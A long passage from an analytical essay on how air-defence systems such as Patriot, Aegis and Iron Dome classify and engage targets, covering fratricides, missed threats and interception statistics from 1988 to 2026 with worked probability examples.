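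Crews also knew little about the rules they were supposed to supervise. The Army's information paper calls their general knowledge of Patriot's initial settings, and of how these affect the battle, "minimal". According to McCarthy, crews could enter the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, among other things, by hand. So the soldiers who could reject the computer's classification often had little idea what it was based on.

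False tracks were a problem before 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, an Army official admitted that Patriots had fired at false targets produced by electronic noise from American equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

### How a very accurate system can produce two fratricides in 11 engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. Even an extremely accurate classifier could produce this record.

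Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose that Patriot wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a threat in one sortie in 20,000, and so made no such mistake in 99.995 per cent of them. The expected number of false targets would be

41,000 / 20,000 ≈ 2

If the system also declared all nine ballistic missiles to be threats, the share of declared threats that were friendly would be

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent

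This illustration uses an error rate chosen to match what happened. A real calculation would have to count radar observations, since many batteries could each observe the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions. If there were four million, two errors would be a rate of one in two million.

The share of declared threats that are friendly depends on the number of real missiles as much as on the quality of the software. With the same flights and error rate, but 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, only 2 declared threats in 902 would be friendly, or about 0.2 per cent. Under the firing threshold described earlier, a commander who thought a false engagement ten times as bad as a leak should fire at every declared threat in the war with 900 missiles, but should require more evidence in the war with nine. A rule that suited a heavy attack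 could therefore be badly wrong in Iraq, even with the same software and the same values.

Counting all the threats together hides a difference between types. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so the only target that American Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate a rate, but the British board was surely right that the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was likely to fire.

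Eleven engagements are also too few to show how often Patriot would make such mistakes in the long run. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. If wars like this one produce two false targets on average, about 13 per cent of them will produce none. The Army may have been lucky in this way in 1991. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war but no fratricide, and he thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

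The calculation assumes that crews fire at everything the computer declares a threat, but they did not. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 false tracks, only 9 of 209 missile tracks were real, about 4 per cent, and crews held their fire on 99 per cent of the false ones. Some of those tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide, and some appeared in the weeks before the invasion. Even so, the figures suggest that crews did not trust the system blindly. Many had learned to doubt it, but they could not reliably recognise a false track in a few seconds.

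### Testing the explanations

People who studied the shootdowns have blamed rules designed for a different war, operator mistakes, failed equipment and the Army's culture. One way to compare these explanations is to ask which changes would have saved each jet. The answers for the Tornado mostly follow the British board's findings, while those for the F/A-18 assume that Hawley is right about the false track.

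| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Yes | Probably not |
| Criteria limited to Iraq's likely weapons | Probably | Probably not |
| Full data link to headquarters | Probably | No, since the command centre shared the error |
| Operator must approve each shot | No, the crew chose to fire | Possibly |
| More time to check before firing | Probably | Probably |

Only the last change would probably have saved both, but it is also the most likely to let a missile through, because a crew that pauses to check every track will sometimes pause over a real missile. These crews expected chemical warheads, and in 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran had failed to fire at a Scud that killed American soldiers.

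The idea that the rules were suited to a different war explains the Tornado shootdown well. It only partly explains the F/A-18 shootdown, because the broad criteria did not cause the interference. In automatic mode, a false track led to a launch as soon as an officer readied the launchers.

The case for operator error is stronger for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers readied, because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and Central Command said it would take no disciplinary action.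 The battery further south shows that a crew could catch the mistake, but it had more time and was not the predicted target. A better-trained officer might have known what the order would do, which would make the mistake more a reason to improve training than to blame him.

Equipment failures started both chains of events. Postol argued that the interceptors' homing was also defective, because they changed course substantially to reach aircraft that were not where the supposed missiles should have been. This fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18 but fits the Tornado less well, since the Patriot crew in that case was tracking the jet itself under the wrong label. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, replied to such criticism by quoting the Defense Science Board's view that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. But equipment failure is a weak explanation by itself, because the Army already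 knew that IFF often failed and still let the computer treat the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

Culture explains why known faults went uncorrected for so long, but the explanation is hard to test, because almost any organisation looks careless after an accident. Hawley also has a stake in it, because the shootdowns proved him right. He had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper, which later appeared as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), *The Human Side of Automation*. In his favour, he made the prediction 11 years in advance, and he also criticises his own profession. His 2007 paper found that two decades of Army human-factors assessments of Patriot had not discussed whether operators could supervise the automation effectively.

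The best evidence for his view came after the shootdowns. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that was supposed to correct the problems from Iraq. Hawley's team found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent" during the test, even though the danger was known by then. The team came under heavy pressure to approve the software for release on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later.

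### What changed afterwards

The quickest change restricted the authority to fire. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Patriot fired no more interceptors in that campaign, and Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so there was no test of whether the policy would let one through. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

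Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes it as a better way to do what crews had tried to do with standby. It would have removed the ambiguity in the order to ready the launchers, but it would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the symbol on the screen. The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the control station to a larger team at battalion level, similar to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers.

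The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. Both changes are inexpensive and address the particular fault in the Tornado, but neither requires Patriot crews to be more sceptical.

Changing the crews proved harder. In his 2017 review, Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong, adding more oversight of decisions to fire, and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications using incidents like those of 2003. But the Army had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley's team had demonstrated how to train operators through deliberate practice on hard cases. The Army let units acquire the extra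 training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode, which he thinks crews may need when many ballistic missiles arrive together. He objects to calling a system supervised just because somebody is sitting at the controls. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and even well-trained people are bad at watching for a rare error over many hours. Tests of later Patriot software still produced mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

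## Other investigated misidentifications and missed threats

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. They did so even though most of their information was correct, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who acted largely on wrong information.

### Iran Air flight 655

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system linked radar, computers and missiles and could follow many tracks at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots, on a commercial air route and with a civilian IFF code. Crew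 members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The F-14 label probably came from an IFF mistake. An operator queried the aircraft while it was near the airport, but his equipment kept querying that area after the airliner had flown on. The military code he picked up most likely came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to read one altitude from a small display, remember it and compare it with the next. Fogarty's team thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had led men who expected an attack to see one, and recommended displaying the change in altitude directly. Later analysts suggested another cause. Aegis had merged two track numbers for the airliner and reassigned the discarded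 one to an American jet, which was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read an accurate altitude, but for the wrong aircraft.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship broadcast several warnings, but most were on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, judged the same track to be no threat. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle, but his judgement is good evidence that the data supported a better decision.

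Rogers also had a recent reason to fear a leak. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the frigate's crew. Suppose a leak would have killed 37 people and a false engagement 290. If every life counts equally, the firing threshold F / (F + L) is 290 / 327, so Rogers should have fired only if he was at least 89 per cent sure that the aircraft was hostile. A captain who thought mainly of his own crew would have needed far less certainty. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. That may be true, but the correct data never reached Rogers.

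### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defence forces were expecting retaliation. Iran's civil accident investigators published their final report in March 2021.

According to the investigators, the crew had moved its Tor launcher, a vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, and had not realigned it with north. A radar like this measures direction relative to the front of the vehicle, and the computer adds the vehicle's heading to get a compass bearing. The stored heading was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so every bearing was wrong by the same amount. As a result, an airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport appeared to be approaching the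 city from the south-west.

The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without approval if he lost contact. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile about half a minute later. A Revolutionary Guards commander had earlier said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

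American doctrine lets a unit that has lost contact continue under its existing rules, which prioritises stopping real threats. Iran's rule was meant to prevent mistaken engagements, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. A lock that prevented firing without a code from headquarters would probably have saved the airliner, but it would also have disabled the battery in a real attack if the enemy had cut its communications.

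The authorities had made a related choice earlier that night by keeping the airport open. Several airliners took off before flight 752, and no American missiles arrived. Because civilian departures were certain and an attack was only possible, a track near the airport was much more likely to be an airliner than a missile, even if its direction was alarming. A forensic team appointed by Canada's government found no evidence that the shootdown was planned. But it criticised Iran's investigators for blaming a low-level crew without explaining why senior officials had left the airspace open and not managed the risk.

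### USS Gettysburg and the returning fighters

Late on 21 December 2024, Navy time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, and nobody died. According to Air Force Times, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

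The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing at the strike group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy inquiry's account of frequent IFF faults and a weak Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D radar plane overhead also had a radar fault.

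The control room changed shifts as the jets returned. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new watch did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" indicating that they were friendly. Air Force Times also reported that observers on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

A calculation shows why the missing fault report mattered. Suppose the crew thinks that an approaching object is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. A missile never answers IFF, and when the equipment works, a jet fails to answer 5 per cent of the time. A silent object is then a missile with probability

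0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95 per cent

If a fault makes half the friendly jets appear silent, the probability drops to 67 per cent. If the fault hides every reply, silence is worthless and the probability stays at 50 per cent. A commander who thinks that a false engagement is four times as bad as a leak needs 80 per cent certainty, and so should fire in the first case and hold fire in the other two. The symbol on the screen is the same in all three. (If the watch is also convinced that every friendly aircraft has landed, the probability is close to 100 per cent whatever the state of the IFF.)

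After the first missile launch, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer responsible for overseeing engagements, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first within about a minute, so only doubt before the first launch, or an immediate order to cease fire after it, could have protected the second jet.

Investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for trusting the ship's technology too much. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful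 backup", meaning sailors willing to challenge a mistaken decision. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch did not understand when the jets would return.

Equipment faults surely contributed to the incident, although The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failure did. The same article lists IFF and radar faults. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. The captain could still have asked whether the equipment was working before he relied on it.

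### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. It did not specify what kind of weapon had hit the jets.

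Within a day, people familiar with the incident suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles and no longer favoured the theory of ground fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Air Data News relays reports that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles. Neither government appears to have published a full inquiry. In December 2026, Abraham's *Iran war* still described the losses as "apparent friendly fire". It also reported a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had hit a US F-16 on 4 December.

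Nobody has published whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried it, who authorised the shots or how long the pilot had to decide. If a pilot chose the targets, the case may reveal very little about the software that ranks threats for ground batteries. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. The failure to stop that drone may have made a mistaken engagement more likely, but there is no public evidence that anyone changed the rules for firing.

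### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot was fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a clock error.

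After Patriot's radar first detected an object, the software predicted where it should be a moment later and checked only the range gate, a small window around that point. If the object was there, the software kept the track; otherwise, it dismissed the first detection as false. The prediction depended on the object's speed and on an accurate measurement of time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was switched on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, much as a third does in decimal. The computer cut it off after 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count had reached 3,600,000, so the error was

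3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres in that time (calculated from the unrounded error). The error is proportional to the running time. The last column is based on Israeli data, which had shown that the window shifted by 20 per cent of its width after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of its width |
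|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.027 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.069 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.343 | 687 | 250% |

After about 20 hours of running, the window would have shifted by 50 per cent, putting a missile that should be at its centre at its edge, and the battery could lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out that the clock error would largely have cancelled out if it had been the same in every calculation, because the software needed the difference between two times. Programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the program but not in others, so the errors no longer matched.

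The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. It corrected the software and warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how long a run was safe. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Three restarts a day would have put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes, or 0.3 per cent of the time. A commander who knew these figures would almost certainly have accepted that interruption.

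Officials had assumed that crews would not run Patriot for so long, because the designers had built it to move often and shoot at aircraft. At Dhahran it stayed in one place to defend against Scuds. The weights assigned to different targets made no difference, because the software discarded the Scud before ranking it.

### Drones at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba

A drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials who said troops there might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time.

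The Army's later inquiry supports a somewhat different explanation. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that investigators blamed the operations centre's leaders and crews for their "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". According to a press account of the inquiry quoted in RedState's *Investigation of Drone Attack on US Base in Jordan Reveals Complacency* (2025), the screen showed an unknown object coming from the south while the watch team and its surveillance camera were following the friendly drone as it landed. The crew apparently never decided whether the enemy drone was friendly or hostile.

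If the crew had confused two drones, it would have needed better identification equipment, but a crew that overlooks an unknown track needs a rule that somebody must investigate it, and enough people to do so while others watch a landing. An alarm that keeps sounding until someone classifies the track could also help, but only if false alarms are rare, because people will soon learn to silence an alarm that sounds for every bird. According to RedState, operators at Tower 22 often could not tell birds from drones and had asked for a better radar without success.

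Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that no radar or other defensive measure detected the drone that killed the six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. No alarm sounded, and a loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. A prioritization rule can rank only detected objects, so the failure to intercept this drone is not evidence that the rule gave the drone or the port a low priority. If the port was given a low priority, that happened earlier, when commanders moved the soldiers there from a larger base to spread out possible targets. Officers told the news agency that the generals in charge knew the port lacked defences against drones. The Army maintains that all its installations in Kuwait had layered defences.

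### Whether more human control would have helped

Decision times in the table are approximate.

| Case | Error | Role of automation | Failed step | Time available | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | False engagement | Tracked the aircraft correctly; displays hid its climb | Reading the data | 3 min 40 s | 290 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | False engagement | Calculated direction from a wrong heading | Alignment, then approval | Under 1 min | 176 |
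| Gettysburg, 2024 | False engagement | Showed friendly jets as unknown | Identification and checking | Not published | 0 |
| Kuwait, 2026 | False engagement | Not published | Not published | Not published | 0 |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Leak | Searched the wrong place | Tracking | None once the Scud arrived | 28 |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Leak | Displayed an unknown object | Attention to the track | Not clear | 3 |
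| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Leak | Did not detect the drone | Detection | None | 6 |

A person chose to fire on flight 655, on flight 752 and from the Gettysburg, so having a human in the loop was not enough to prevent any of the three incidents. Other kinds of human control might have prevented them. On the Vincennes, a second officer assigned to read the altitude independently could have challenged the reports of a dive. Software could have corrected those reports at least as well by displaying "climbing" next to the track. The Vincennes crew needed better automation more than it needed further authority over the machine.

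Approval from headquarters offered the best chance of saving flight 752, because an officer with a correct air picture could have recognised the airliner. Iran already required that approval, but the operator fired without it. On the Gettysburg, requiring a second officer's approval would not have helped if that officer also believed that the IFF was working and all the jets had landed, as the captain did. An officer who had authority to stop the launch and was in contact with the carrier's flight controllers would have had independent information.

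At Dhahran, the crew could not approve an engagement because the computer never presented one for approval. They could have prevented the failure by restarting the system, but only if someone had told them how often to do it. At Tower 22, more attentive operators could probably have given soldiers some warning, though it is less certain that the base could have shot the drone down. Human control over firing was irrelevant at Port Shuaiba. The Kuwaiti case is impossible to judge until investigators publish who or what identified the jets.

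### Limits of the inquiries

These cases make human supervision seem to fail more often than it does. Suppose that a defence's computers wrongly label 100 friendly aircraft as threats, and that officers catch 95 of the mistakes. The other five end in disaster, and investigators find that an officer approved each shot. Someone who reads only those five investigations will conclude that human approval is useless, though it prevented the other 95 mistaken shots. The public knows about the third jet near the Gettysburg only because the ship fired at the other two.

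Error rates also cannot be compared, because the rate of false engagements depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft crews correctly left alone, and the Navy has not published that number. Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident, which gives some idea of how many real threats crews faced. Reported successes can be uncertain too. The Patriot project manager reported a 70 per cent success rate against Scuds in 1991, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that his two main documents did not support it.

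Most of the investigators worked for the force or government responsible. The Navy's published report on flight 655 did not disclose that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer at the time of the shootdown, acknowledged this on television in 1992. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down flight 752, and its civil investigators depended on the military for their account of the launch. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) reports that Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded at Port Shuaiba, called for an outside inquiry. The Army's report on that attack has more than 50 blank pages and offers little analysis of how to prevent another.

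Self-investigation does not always protect senior officers, however. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the Gettysburg inquiry, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk, an admission that is credible because it was against his interest. But the Navy blacked out many of the inquiry's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check whether the inquiry traced the error to the rules for firing or only to the people who applied them. Recordings would help, but crews do not always make them. Postol told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004) that the battery that shot down the British Tornado was not running its data recorder. Of these accounts, the Dhahran audit is the easiest to check, because auditors from outside the Army wrote it and anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

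## Selective interception in wartime since 2011

Accident investigators examine one decision at a time, but wartime totals give a rough idea of how often a defence lets threats through when its rules work as intended, and what those threats hit.

### Iron Dome's campaigns and the dispute over them

Iron Dome shot down its first rocket in April 2011. Most of the 1,506 rockets fired during eight days of fighting in November 2012 fell on open ground. The Israeli military counted 421 interceptions and 58 hits on built-up areas in that fighting. In the summer of 2014, it counted about 4,600 rockets and mortar rounds and 735 interceptions. It reported success rates of 84 per cent for 2012 and about 90 per cent for 2014.

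A 90 per cent interception rate means that the batteries engaged about 815 projectiles in 2014 and missed about 80. But the military counted 224 hits on built-up areas that summer, so at least 140 of them must have come from projectiles that no battery engaged, which the official rate leaves out. Some of these were probably mortar rounds that arrived too quickly. Others may have hit towns with no battery nearby, or hit houses when the software had predicted they would land on open ground.

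Theodore Postol, the MIT scientist who criticised Patriot, argued that most of the interceptions had not destroyed the warhead. A rocket carries its warhead near the nose, so he reasoned that an interceptor must approach almost head-on for its fragments to hit the warhead. He studied amateur videos of smoke trails, and many of the interceptors seemed to have approached from the side or from behind. An interceptor exploding in those positions might tear open the rocket's motor, but the warhead would still fall and explode. In 2014 he put the true success rate at about 5 per cent or less, and attributed the small number of deaths to sirens and shelters.

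Critics such as Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defence organisation, replied that the videos show the interceptor's smoke but rarely the rocket, whose motor has already burned out. Without both paths, nobody can measure the angle at which the interceptor and rocket met.

The number of explosions on the ground is a better test. If Iron Dome had destroyed only 5 per cent of the 735 rockets it claimed, about 700 more warheads would have come down in or near built-up areas, and residents would have noticed. That makes Postol's figure very hard to believe. It doesn't prove the official figure, because some intercepted rockets would have landed harmlessly in a park or on a road. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, compared casualties and damage per rocket with those in conflicts before Iron Dome, and estimated in 2018 that the system had stopped 59 to 75 per cent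 of threatening rockets in 2014, but less than 32 per cent in 2012. His method assumes that rockets and sheltering habits had not changed much, so these figures are rough, but they do not depend on the military's judgement of what counts as an interception.

### Iranian missiles in 2024 and 2025

An Iranian ballistic missile can carry half a tonne of explosives or more, so letting one land is a much bigger decision than ignoring a rocket from Gaza. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), a study for JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation, reports that about 180 Iranian missiles reached Israeli airspace on 1 October 2024 and about 100 struck Israeli bases. Israel had evacuated several bases beforehand. It concentrated its Arrow interceptors on key assets, especially radars, and deliberately let some missiles hit other places.

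Letting some missiles through was probably sensible, since an empty hangar is easier to replace than a radar. The Times of Israel reports that the military put its success rate for June 2025 at around 90 per cent, similar to its rates for Iran's two attacks in 2024. But if 100 of 180 missiles struck bases in October 2024, the defence stopped at most 80, or 44 per cent. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the military left out the missiles it had chosen to let through.

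Iran and Israel fought for 12 days in June 2025, and Iran's missiles killed about 30 people. Cicurel, the military and ACLED, which records armed conflicts worldwide, published totals. So did two Israeli research centres, the Alma Center in *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* and the BESA Center in *The Israel–Iran War*.

| Source | Missiles fired at Israel | Hits counted | Interception rate |
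|---|---|---|---|
| Cicurel | 574 | 49 on populated areas, infrastructure and bases | 85% |
| Alma Center | 525 | 50–60 on the home front | 86% |
| BESA Center | About 550 | 59–64 on Israeli soil | Not given |
| The Times of Israel | About 550 | At least 31 in populated areas | About 90% |
| ACLED | Not given | At least 36, excluding open areas | 80–90% |

The totals agree fairly well, but the interception rate depends on which missiles are counted. By Cicurel's figures, 532 missiles threatened Israeli territory, and the defenders tried to stop 322 and succeeded with 273. That is 85 per cent of the missiles they engaged and 51 per cent of those that threatened Israel. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* reports that 86 per cent of missiles "launched from Iran toward Israeli territory" were intercepted.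 Taken literally, that would require more than 450 interceptions, so the ministry presumably meant 86 per cent of the missiles engaged.

Two of Cicurel's counts also match suspiciously well. The defenders fired at and missed 49 missiles, and 49 missiles hit something that mattered. If the counts are independent, every missile the defenders missed did damage and none that they left alone did, which would have required remarkably accurate prediction. More likely, someone calculated the number of engagements by adding interceptions to impacts, in which case the data can't show whether the decisions to hold fire were correct.

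It is also unclear how many such decisions there were. In June 2025 the defenders did not engage 252 of the 574 missiles, but some of those broke down by themselves. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* estimates that about 10 per cent of Iran's missiles failed in October 2024. At that rate, about 57 of the 574 would have failed, and the defenders would have left roughly 195 working missiles alone. American officials thought that half of Iran's missiles had failed in April 2024, and at that rate failures could account for all 252.

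Estimates of how many interceptors were used vary even more. The United States helped defend Israel with THAAD, a land-based system that stops ballistic missiles at high altitude, and with ship-launched SM-3 missiles. Cicurel estimates that the United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s. Other estimates of the THAAD interceptors fired are 92, from a congressional study described in Globes' *Are there sufficient interceptors for the Iran war?*, and 100 to 250, from a think tank cited in The New York Times' *Israel Facing Prospect of War With a Depleted Missile Defense*. Arms Control Wonk counted at least 39 THAAD, 34 Arrow 3 and about nine Arrow 2 interceptors in a Jordanian photographer's videos, which covered only some of the attacks.

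Cicurel also says the American interceptors made up about 70 per cent of the total. That implies about 330 altogether, or roughly one for each missile engaged. This seems too low, since the defence often fires several interceptors at one missile, so Israel probably used more of its own than he assumed.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and heavy fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran fired nearly 30 more missiles at Israel in early June, according to Space War's *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday*. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that peace talks had stalled and that the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. Nobody appears to have published full totals for the fighting since April.

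Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives the military's count up to the ceasefire as about 550 missiles fired at Israel, another 850 at Gulf states, and 90 impacts in Israel. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) also cites the military, but gives a figure of about 650 missiles. Israel National News reports an Israeli institute's count of 570 missiles that entered Israeli territory. The figure of 650 may include missiles that failed on the way.

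Armstrong (2026) notes that Iran fired at least 5,400 missiles and drones in the first four weeks, less than a tenth of them at Israel. In *The Eroding Shield*, Cicurel (2026) estimates that defenders across the region stopped more than 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and drones. He counts over 180 hits by drones and over 90 by ballistic missiles, but Iran launched many more drones, so their hit rate was slightly lower, at about 5 per cent compared with about 6 per cent for ballistic missiles.

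Of the 90 impacts in Israel, 64 came from missiles with cluster warheads, which open high in the air and scatter dozens of small bombs over several kilometres. An interceptor has to destroy the missile before the warhead opens. The Jerusalem Post explains that if the interceptor hits only the missile's body, the warhead can fly on and still scatter its bombs. Postol thought he saw a similar problem in the Iron Dome videos.

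According to Cicurel, Israeli officials acknowledged on 19 March that the military was not intercepting some of the small bombs, to save interceptors, because the bombs were less dangerous than large warheads. Human Rights Watch (2026) relays a stronger claim, that the military does not try to intercept cluster munitions at all. That is probably an overstatement, since Fabian reports in *IDF indicates that it’s not running ‘critically low’ on missile interceptors* that Iron Dome and David's Sling were shooting at them.

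The policy relies on people taking shelter. By late March cluster munitions had killed nine people, none of them in a shelter, which the military could cite as evidence that its assumption about shelters was right. But Cicurel's 2025 study found that 56 per cent of Israeli homes have no shelter, and that the shortage is worst in Arab areas. Some residents can reach a public shelter in time, but others, including many in the Negev villages, cannot. A rule that treats small bombs as a minor threat therefore exposes them to much more danger than people with reinforced rooms.

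Over the first two weeks, 3 per cent of the missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. Between 13 and 22 March the share averaged about 27 per cent. Cicurel attributes the increase to the difficulty of stopping cluster missiles and to the decision not to intercept everything, but the published figures do not separate the two.

### Arad and Dimona

On the evening of Saturday 21 March, two Iranian missiles with large conventional warheads hit the southern cities of Arad and Dimona and injured nearly 200 people. Crews had tried several times to stop them with David's Sling, the layer of Israel's defences between Iron Dome and Arrow. David's Sling was designed mainly for heavy rockets and cruise missiles, but its maker, Rafael, had recently upgraded it to intercept ballistic missiles.

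A former senior Israeli officer told Globes that the preferred order was to fire Arrow 3 first, then Arrow 2, and only then David's Sling or THAAD. Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* reports that officials linked the use of David's Sling to the reserves available in a long war. Price mattered less, although a David's Sling interceptor costs about $320,000, half as much as an Arrow 3. Calcalist's *Israel needs significantly more Arrow 3 interceptors* also says managing stocks mattered more than cost. Ynet and Calcalist are sister publications and share much of their reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

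Saving an Arrow interceptor makes sense if a later missile would be more dangerous or would otherwise face no interceptor. If the later missile is just like the one heading for Arad, and David's Sling could engage either, saving the Arrow only changes where and when the greater risk falls.

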